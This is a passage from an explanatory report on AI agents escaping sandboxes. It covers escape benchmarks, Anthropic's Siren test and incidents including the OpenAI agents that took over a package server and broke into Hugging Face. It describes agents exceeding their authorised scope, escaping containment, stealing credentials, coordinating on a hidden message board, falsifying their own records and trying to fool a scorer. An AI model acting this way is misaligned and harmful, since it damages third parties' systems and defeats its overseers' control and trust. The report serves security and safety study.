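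These findings are good evidence that the paths existed in particular versions of the products, but very weak evidence that an agent would take them unprompted. Pillar's researchers chose the route themselves, and the attack they had in mind starts with hidden instructions in a project. The contest also required a web page, project or file that the contestant controlled. Some makers do now consider that an agent might be hostile. For example, the published description of Cursor's folder flaw says that a malicious agent could exploit it after a harmless request from the user, but nobody had reported an agent doing so.

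### Which surfaces researchers study

Rashidi's survey sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories. The two largest, permission systems and tests of whether agents can escape, have six papers each. Isolation designs have five and MCP has four. Two papers cover credentials and two cover gaps between checking and acting. One covers network traffic control and one covers packaged skills and plugins.

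The one paper on network traffic mainly concerns messages between agents, and it would not have uncovered a flaw like Vercel's. No category covers package installers, or the editors and other trusted programs that act on an agent's files, though several of Pillar's findings concern those programs. These counts are only a rough guide to which subjects researchers have neglected. The survey puts each paper in only one category, even if it covers several subjects, and leaves out most of what companies publish about their own products. Security companies may have concentrated on editors because academics hadn't.

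Rashidi also found that none of the five papers on isolation or the six on permissions compared its system with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark. An operator who has time to set up only one can't tell from these papers which would stop more attacks. Every enforcement system in the survey also relied on its rules being written correctly, but much of what went wrong in Cursor, Codex and Antigravity was in the rules.

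Only one of the 39 papers measures how often agents go beyond a harmless task without anyone attacking them. It used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products. When the researchers stated in the prompt what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code never took an action outside that scope. When they removed the statement, it took such actions in up to 17.1% of cases. Rashidi suspects that the agent was responding to the sentence about its limits rather than working them out from the task. The agent's permissions allowed all of these actions, so the figure is not an escape rate. To find out whether an agent can and will exploit a flaw, researchers have to give it one and record what it does.

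## Controlled tests of whether agents can escape

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and UK AISI built 18 deliberately weakened containers, put agents inside and told them to get out. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, is probably the most direct public measurement of whether agents can escape containers.

### A container inside a virtual machine

The flag is a line of text in a file on the outer virtual machine, which counts as the host in this test. An agent that reads the file has escaped from the container, but it would still have to break the hypervisor to reach a real computer. The harness runs outside both layers and gives the agent only two tools, a shell in the container and a way to submit the flag.

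In most tasks the agent has administrator rights inside the container. It also has an internet connection, but no search tool. The prompt includes the fact that the agent is in a container, the flag's location and permission to do anything necessary, but not the container's weakness.

| Layer | Tasks | Classes of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (software that manages containers across many machines) | 4 | Excessive permissions, an exposed internal service, unsafe file copying, unchecked settings |
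| Runtime (software that starts containers and sets their limits) | 8 | Excessive privileges, access to the container service, a writable host folder, two old flaws in runc |
| Kernel | 6 | Visible host processes, missing permission checks, timing errors, memory errors |

Every weakness is of a documented kind with a published exploit, and the team ran a reference solution for each task to confirm that the task could be solved. They left out zero-days, hypervisor escapes, hardware leaks and flaws in particular applications.

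One expert graded the 18 tasks from 1 to 5 by estimating how long each would take a security professional who knows container escapes. Level 1 means under ten minutes and level 5 means one to two hours. Two more experts graded the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on 9 to 11 tasks, and their grades never differed by more than two levels.

### What the scores count

The first round covered nine models released in 2025. Each model attempted every task five times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both solved the tasks at levels 1 and 2 every time and succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3. Marchand and colleagues reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a model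 that anyone can download, in 16%. Many runs cost about a dollar.

The paper also gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, which it describes as a share of runs, but the figure is a share of tasks. The detailed results show that Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once.

One of those ten is a level 5 task that Opus 4.5 solved in two runs out of five, which contradicts the reported zero. Opus 4.5 also found an unintended way through that task, so the team may have discounted those runs when it reported zero. In the detailed results, Opus 4.5's success rate per run is 0.52 instead of 0.49, apparently because they leave out runs interrupted by technical errors.

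The difference between success per run and success in several runs matters because an agent, or someone misusing one, can often try again. Suppose each run costs a dollar and gives an agent a 0.4 chance of escaping, independent of the other runs. Five runs would then cost five dollars, and the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92.

This calculation works for a single task but not for an average over several. Opus 4.5's 0.40 at level 3 is an average over seven tasks. It solved two of them in every run, one in four runs out of five, and the other four in none. Over five attempts, it therefore solved three of the seven tasks, or 0.43, well below 0.92. GPT-5 solved the same three tasks and failed the same four. Repetition helps much more when an agent's success depends on luck than when the agent lacks knowledge or a skill that the task requires.

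Five runs are also too few to show that an agent can't do something. Zero successes out of five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 0.43, at the 95% confidence level.

### The test runs out of hard tasks

Within two months of publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues updated the paper because newer models did much better. In the update, they allowed 100 million tokens per run.

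| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Success per run | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.50 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 0.68 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 | 18 of 18 |

The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer runs than GPT-5.4 Pro but solved one more task.

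The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56% with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, to 100% with Mythos Preview, which it announced less than five months later, in April 2026. Mythos Preview had a token budget 40 times larger, which may explain some of the gain. But it also did clearly better than three other new models with the same budget, so the budget can't explain all of it.

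The experts' grades poorly predicted which tasks agents would find difficult. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of its level 5 runs but only 30% of its level 4 runs, and the other three never solved a level 4 task. Two of the three level 5 tasks use kernel flaws from 2017. An agent may largely remember published exploits for such flaws, which would let it skip the research that makes these tasks slow for a person. The level 4 tasks also have published exploits, but solving them may depend more on how the parts of a particular set-up fit together.

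No SandboxEscapeBench scores seem to be public for the models of autumn 2026. They would add little, since April's best model could solve every task now in the public set. AISI's own account of the project, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, mentions a private set of tasks for internal use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement on other cybersecurity benchmarks.

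### Budgets, hints and crashes

In the first round, the success rate across all tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount to the success rate. Single tasks can behave quite differently. In one, nearly all successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent must do a certain amount of work and will fail if it is cut off early. In another, successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts might work better than one long one. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating a failure at a small budget as evidence that a weakness is safe.

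To separate finding a weakness from exploiting it, the researchers repeated the test with hints that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did much better with a hint, so finding the weakness seems to be the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things about its surroundings while it searches, and that a hint makes it stop searching too soon. That is a guess, and a safer conclusion is that hiding a weakness slows some agents much more than others.

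Some models scored badly partly because they stopped early. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, well below the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped using its tools before its tokens ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 didn't stop early in any of its failed runs. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained language that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation, even though the prompt had already given permission. Its score therefore reflects both ability and willingness, and a more persuasive prompt might raise it.

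DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, invented flags, submitting an average of 21 wrong ones per run and 94 in one run. A judge that relied on the agent's own report would have counted many of these runs as escapes, which is a good reason to score runs by checking the flag.

The stronger models often failed because they crashed the sandbox. In the longer runs, an agent sometimes tried an exploit that broke the container or virtual machine, which left the agent unable to continue. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, and in 47% to 65% of the failed runs of the other three models in the table with the larger budget. Scores on hard tasks levelled off at large budgets, but because of the crashes, Marchand and colleagues can't tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

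They count a crash as a failure because it would alert a real operator and end the agent's work. That makes sense for measuring whether the agent gets the flag, but 18 of the 75 crashes they identified took down the virtual machine, which represents the host. On a machine shared with other customers, as with Januscape, a crash like that would do damage outside the sandbox.

### Four solutions the designers had missed

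While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four ways to the flag that the team had not planned.

Two of them had nothing to do with the planted weaknesses. The tool that created the virtual machines gives new machines a standard login that its makers publish, and the container could contact the virtual machine over an internal network. One model guessed the standard username and password. Another remembered that the tool also has a standard, publicly available digital key and logged in with that. The tool normally replaces this key when a machine starts, but a benchmark setting had turned this off. The team then disabled password logins and let the tool create a new key for each machine.

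The other two solutions each used a kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the planted one. The designers had to run an old kernel to plant an old flaw, and that kernel contained other flaws too. The team fixed one task by removing an unneeded kernel feature and the other by taking a permission away from the container.

The kernel cases are weaker evidence about designers in general, because few people who want a secure sandbox would choose a kernel that was years out of date. The login cases are stronger evidence, because the designers were security specialists focused on escapes and still left a well-known password on the machine that held the flag. The standard login makes new virtual machines convenient to use, and the internal network is an ordinary feature of containers. The weakness came from having both, as we would expect from the theory's point about combinations of components.

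The reference solutions could not have revealed the unplanned routes, because running one shows only that the planned route works. The team found the unplanned routes by reading the records of successful runs and comparing what the model did with what they had expected. An operator of an ordinary sandbox has no planned route to compare with, and may not keep such detailed records. AISI says the episode illustrates how easily gaps get into containers, even when the designers are security-conscious.

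### What other capture-the-flag tests measure

Scores from other security benchmarks often appear in discussions of sandbox escapes, though most of these benchmarks test something else.

*Cybench* (2024) uses 40 tasks from human capture-the-flag competitions. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, a firmer basis than an expert's estimate. In 2024, the best models, without help, solved tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Marchand and colleagues report that the best scores then rose from about 10% to 82% in roughly 18 months. The tasks are general security puzzles, so a high score shows broad skill that would help a model escape a sandbox, but doesn't show that it can escape one.

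*CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and tests whether the agent can write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark has 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects. In the original tests, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of them with extended reasoning and 7.7% without. Agents sometimes triggered a different flaw from the one described, and they found zero-days when the researchers let them search freely. Triggering a flaw is well short of exploiting it. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks that also require the agent to find the flaw and repair it.

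*ExploitGym* gives the agent an input that triggers a flaw, which is where CyberGym's tasks end, and requires a working exploit that runs code with rights the agent shouldn't have. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 the Linux kernel. The kernel tasks come closest to an escape because the agent's code runs under process limits in a virtual machine, and the agent can read the flag only by taking over that machine's kernel. Claude Mythos Preview solved 12 of the kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 22, while no other model solved more than one.

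Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym, about 17% of the tasks, aren't comparable with its 84% on SandboxEscapeBench. Every SandboxEscapeBench task has a known solution, while some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym also gave agents only one attempt of two hours. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks near the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after 30 minutes.

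ExploitGym counts a run as a success only if the agent captures the flag using the flaw it was given. A second AI agent reads the record of each run to check this. On a sample of 58 runs, one of the two judging systems agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used the intended flaw for only 120. In most of the other cases, the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for something else.

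These 159 flags are errors to remove from a test of one particular skill, but anyone who has to contain an agent would count them as successes for the agent, because it doesn't matter which flaw it used. ExploitGym shows that strong agents regularly switch to a different flaw, whereas SandboxEscapeBench's four unplanned solutions could have been isolated oversights.

The main results came from programs with common protections switched off, including one that hides where things are in memory so that an attacker can't predict the right address. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. The researchers also ran the tests without the companies' usual safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. InfoQ (2026) reports that ExploitGym was also the test OpenAI's models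 were taking when they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, grades attempts to exploit V8 in five steps up to full code execution, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Because it measures how close a failed attempt came, it could give earlier warning of improving models than a test that counts only complete exploits. Exploit development still seems to be near the limit of what many developers' models can do. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, uses CyberGym and capture-the-flag tasks for its main comparisons and reserves ExploitBench and ExploitGym for testing the upper limits of ability.

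Like SandboxEscapeBench, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* tests escapes from containers. Eight of its 15 challenges are escapes, three involve getting data past network restrictions, and four involve finding planted passwords and keys. To pass an escape challenge, the agent must write a file on the host, which is harder than reading one and usually more dangerous.

In early results on seven of the escape challenges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed the same five. The equal scores are suspicious because GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than the other two. The prompts contained hints about techniques, which probably explain much of the models' success. All three failed one of the remaining challenges because the container lacked files they needed to build the exploit, so that failure doesn't reflect their ability.

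The eighth escape challenge is an ordinary container with no planted weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to get out of it. This is only one result from a 2025 model, but it is a useful comparison that SandboxEscapeBench lacks, since all 18 of its containers have a flaw.

Other tests examine the agent's behaviour or the tester's own software. Rashidi describes RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code. The 19 models tested were better at rejecting dangerous system operations than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval checks a testing framework for leaks and unauthorised changes when it runs a model's code. What happened with the standard login gives testers good reason to run a similar check on their own software.

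### An agent against an up-to-date virtual machine

All the successful escapes in SandboxEscapeBench's first round relied on flaws that were already public, so an operator could hope that installing updates promptly and using a virtual machine would be enough to contain an agent. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August test of this. A researcher at the security company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, the kind of virtual machine they normally used as a sandbox and told the model to retrieve a flag from the host.

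After about an hour, the agent crashed the host while trying an exploit it had built for Januscape, which was then only a few weeks old. The researcher installed the latest kernel that their version of Linux offered. The agent then escaped by combining two flaws in the software that provides networking for virtual machines. The software's developers had already fixed both flaws, but the fixes had not reached this version of Linux, and one had not been labelled as a security fix.

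For the third round, the researcher built the newest version of the virtual machine software with only the features they needed. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches and escaped by chaining four flaws, three of which were zero-days. The researcher mainly restarted the host when it froze. In another test, against a microVM system called Firecracker, the agent crashed the host but did not escape.

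Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but under SandboxEscapeBench's rules the Januscape crash would count as a failure, leaving two. The test was also easier than escaping a normal sandbox. The agent's process ran on the host, outside the virtual machine it was supposed to escape, so the researcher had to rely on checking the final exploit for cheating. The host's protections against processor leaks were switched off, though the agent couldn't reliably exploit this. One researcher tested one model on one machine, so the test gives no success rate.

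It is still strong evidence on the narrower question of whether agents can find new flaws in a sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench can't test this, because its designers planted only old flaws. Here an agent found several new ones in widely used software that people had reviewed for years, and combined them into a working escape. The Januscape attempt also shows that an operator may have little time to install a patch, even if nobody has published an exploit.

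### Ability and inclination

In all these escape tests, the agent was told to escape or given a goal that required it. SandboxEscapeBench's prompt describes the agent as a well-intentioned researcher who has permission. A model that escapes under these conditions has shown that it can follow the instruction and has the skill to carry it out. Its score doesn't measure what it would do if it found the same weakness during an unrelated task, such as fixing a bug in an online shop.

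The scores also apply only to sandboxes that have a weakness. They can't show on their own how often agents escape in practice, because SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure how many real sandboxes have such weaknesses, how often agents try to use them, or how often an operator notices in time. AISI considers the simpler misconfigurations common in developers' tools and hastily built test systems, but doesn't give a number. Nobody was monitoring the containers in the tests, so agents didn't have to avoid detection.

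Other features of the test would make real agents look less capable than they are. The agents worked alone in a simple harness, without a search tool or lasting memory, and some refused. Mythos Preview's score of 0.84 could therefore be too high or too low for any particular deployment. The scores are more useful for comparing models and finding out which weaknesses current agents can exploit.

Anthropic built a separate test of whether models are inclined to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something outside that would help with the task. The test used 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait might be a file, a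 password or a simulated internet service. The prompt could add pressure, such as urgency, but never included an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a stronger outer sandbox surrounded the weak one.

Siren separately counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, uses what it finds there, and uses it without a reasonable claim to permission. Mythos 5 used what it found without such a claim in 25.8% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newest models in the test, the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, did so in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32%. The low figures will reassure an operator who cares mainly about the model's motives, but the higher ones matter more to an operator who needs the boundary to hold, because even a harmless look outside means that the sandbox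 has failed.

Anthropic points out that these percentages aren't real-world rates, since every scenario combined a faulty sandbox with a temptation. The company was also testing its own models, and it isn't sure why the newer ones behave better, though it suspects that training examples of respecting boundaries helped. SandboxEscapeBench leaves open whether agents will escape without being told to. Siren shows that they sometimes do go through a gap in the sandbox because something on the other side would help them finish the job.

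## Incidents in which agents exploited a flaw to get out

Before Anthropic built Siren, one of its models had already done more than a tester asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test in which a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model developed what Anthropic calls a moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message. The researcher, who was in a park at the time, found out from an unexpected email.

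Up to that point the model had followed its instructions. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. This may have been riskier than the escape, since anyone who found the pages could have learned how to get out of the same sandbox.

Anthropic does not count the episode as a full escape from containment. The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and in this test the model did not show that it could reach its weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. But the same document describes early versions of the model searching for credentials during internal use. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services and its source code repository.

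Anthropic first gave its staff access to the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. The company admits that it didn't know at the time how much risk the early versions posed, because its automated audits poorly imitate long sessions on computers with a network connection. All the severe incidents involved versions that had not yet received some of the most effective training.

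Outside testers found an early version of the model very capable of escaping through known flaws and misconfigurations, but it found no new exploit in a well-configured sandbox with current patches. Four months later, the agent in Trail of Bits' test found three previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in virtual machine software.

### Claude Cowork and the Mac's disk

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had escaped from a virtual machine. Outside researchers arranged this escape. Oren Yomtov, then at Accomplish AI, connected a folder to a new session and sent the agent one short message. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, and no permission prompt appeared.

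The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that Cowork ran in a Linux virtual machine with write access to the Mac's file system. Only the virtual machine's administrator was supposed to be able to use that access, and the agent ran under an ordinary account. But a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary account gain administrator rights, so the agent could reach everything the Mac's user could.

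The agent did not need to attack the hypervisor. People choose a virtual machine because it should contain an agent even after the agent takes over the guest's kernel. Cowork's designers gave up that advantage when they relied on the same kernel to control access to the Mac.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* is wrong to call the flaw a zero-day, because the article itself says that Linux's developers had fixed it in mid-June. The virtual machine was presumably running an older kernel. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, which takes the agent off the Mac, but people who still ran it locally remained exposed. According to Techzine, Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users had been potentially vulnerable before the change. The demonstration shows that an agent could escape by this route, but it is no evidence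 that Cowork would have looked for the route during somebody's office work.

### An hour's work to post a result

An OpenAI model looked for a way out while doing other work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those.

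The sandbox blocked access to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then submitted its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on the method.

Earlier models had met the same obstacle and stopped trying. If the flaw already existed when they ran, OpenAI's record of no escapes reflected how soon those models stopped and was little evidence that the sandbox was secure. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the new model, then restored it with a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

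### From a missing file to a crashed server

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the day it discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its August technical report on the incident traces the trouble to the spring and to the package server, the internal machine from which agents fetched software. The server ran Artifactory, a product made by JFrog.

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had blocked its internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The package server was one of the few things the agent could contact, and the agent tried to make the server fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the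 next day, and the message board grew from them.

By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. A team at OpenAI saw some of this around the time it happened.

The next stage began on 26 June, when agents taking ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into exploits, found a previously unknown flaw in how the server renewed credentials. They used it to turn their shared credential into an administrator's, and within three days they were running their own commands on the server.

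On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until they sent the server so much traffic that it went down late on 4 July. While repairing it, OpenAI's staff found an account the agents had created and other signs that the agents had administrator control. The company took the server offline, reported the flaw to JFrog and built a replacement without the shared credential. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

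Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the new server. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate, previously unknown flaw. Later that day, agents set up a new message board. On 9 July, two of them independently took control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out through the package server instead.

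### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them to the message board.

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it so visitors can see its contents. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server disclose some of its files, including credentials for other systems. Less than 12 hours later an agent got a server to run a command. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of these servers, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. They had also used Hugging Face's credentials to join its private network.

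Woodward, an outside expert quoted in Scientific American, saw no wholly new hacking method in the incident. Woodward found it notable that the agent combined several flaws and kept pursuing its aim into a live system. This description fits the theory's prediction about combinations, but it also fits many human intruders.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

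On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm, this time about activity in the company's own systems. Over the next few hours agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. They then used a recent but publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container to its host, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. Three minutes earlier, an agent in one of the tests had solved its exercise in the intended way.

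OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the last serious activity there. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

Some readers thought the story was a marketing stunt when OpenAI published it on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points out that Hugging Face would have had to take part in the stunt. Hugging Face had described the attack and reported it to the police before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI.

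### What METR and Redwood Research found

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with Redwood Research, another research organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

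OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 communicated on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents assigned work to one another and let others veto risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the rest. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions.

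OpenAI first said that the models had been after test solutions. METR gives a different explanation. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check that the agent used the assigned flaw, and they expected to fail that check. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI wasn't running the check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their flags.

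The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on numbers. METR had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, because another agent's work on a task can reveal both the solution and the score it received.

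The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to join and another that avoided the most destructive options, but such hesitation very rarely stopped the agents.

METR's access had several limits:

- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records come from 7 July or later. The earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside the scope, as were the company's safeguards and its response.
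- The researchers could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or fetch data from OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions without saying so.
- There was far too much material to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

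METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating the text, it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

The claim that the agents collaborated therefore has good independent support. METR estimates that its records cover slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board during the main week. But OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew, why they let the June run continue and how they decided to restart in July.

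### The assumptions behind the sandbox

The main flaws were in different programs and belong to different classes.

| Where the flaw was | The assumption that failed | What agents gained | The repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server, fetching on a user's behalf | The server contacts outside addresses only to collect packages | Internet access in May and again in July | OpenAI restricted requests on 5 and 6 July, then removed the server from its agents' environment after 20 July |
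| Package server, renewing credentials | A limited credential stays limited | Administrator rights on 26 June | OpenAI blocked the function and told JFrog |
| Package server, reading package data | The server checks the data before it can have any effect | Code execution and administrator rights on 13 July | OpenAI blocked the route on 20 July and helped JFrog to test patches |
| Hugging Face, opening datasets | A dataset contains only data | Private files, then code execution on 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access and replaced credentials |
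| Linux kernel on OpenAI's host | A container still isolates programs if its host has a known flaw | Control of the host on 19 July | OpenAI rebuilt the affected machines and required microVMs for agents |

OpenAI had put the package server there as a safety measure, and the network controls stopped the agent that tried to connect directly. But the company treated the server as a utility, when it was a large program that had an outside connection and accepted input from every sandbox. It could also renew credentials and run add-on scripts, neither of which an agent needs for installing a package. The agents used both functions, which is broadly consistent with the theory's prediction about unused functions.

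The shared credential made the server easier to run, but it also made it harder to keep the agents separate. Agents used it to create the first message board, and on 26 June agents turned it into an administrator's credential. Removing it in July closed that route, but agents could still communicate through a new board because this needed only the permissions for installing packages, and the server was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

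The runs were not independent, although OpenAI thought of them that way and each agent had its own container. If one agent in a thousand can find a way out, about ten of 10,000 isolated agents would escape. But if those ten can leave instructions where the others will look, the number that escape depends on how many read them.

Information also passed from one run to later ones. OpenAI had trained its internal model while agents were using the old message board and reaching the internet through the server. The company wiped the server on 6 July, which erased that board, but agents running the internal model built the new one two days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make themselves administrators again.

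The June alert is troubling because the monitoring worked. Within about a day of the administrator break-in, staff learned that agents were using the server as a route to other machines, and they correctly identified the test responsible. Perhaps a network scan seemed normal during a hacking test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Stopping that one run probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, though. The agents of 8 July used a different flaw, and the model behind most of the activity had already learned to look for flaws. The restart on 7 July seems the more serious mistake. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the server completely, but the people leading the response didn't understand what the message board meant. They repaired the flaw they had found and gave the agents a new copy of the same program, just as VMware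 had repaired one fault in its shared folders and left the faulty check in place.

### Why an impossible task can lead to a break-in

According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because an agent can sometimes get the flag through another flaw, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag.

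Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up nearly 50 times as often as the other 700.

An agent with an impossible task eventually runs out of legitimate ideas, and if it doesn't give up, it can only try things that break the rules. An agent with a solvable task has a good chance of capturing its flag and stopping before that happens.

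Persistence can then lead to damage even if the agent becomes no more inclined to break rules. If an agent had a 2% chance of trying something forbidden in each hour of failure, one that finished in two hours would have about a 4% chance of trying it, and one that failed for 48 hours would have a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. These numbers are invented, but many of the agents in July did run for several days. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This finding is hard to separate from the one about unsolved tasks, because agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve.

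Models differ in how readily they stop. In the original ExploitGym tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished early because they had judged the flaw impossible to exploit, according to the paper as quoted by Willison. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor. A benchmark that counts only captured flags gives no credit for stopping, even when the task is impossible and stopping is correct.

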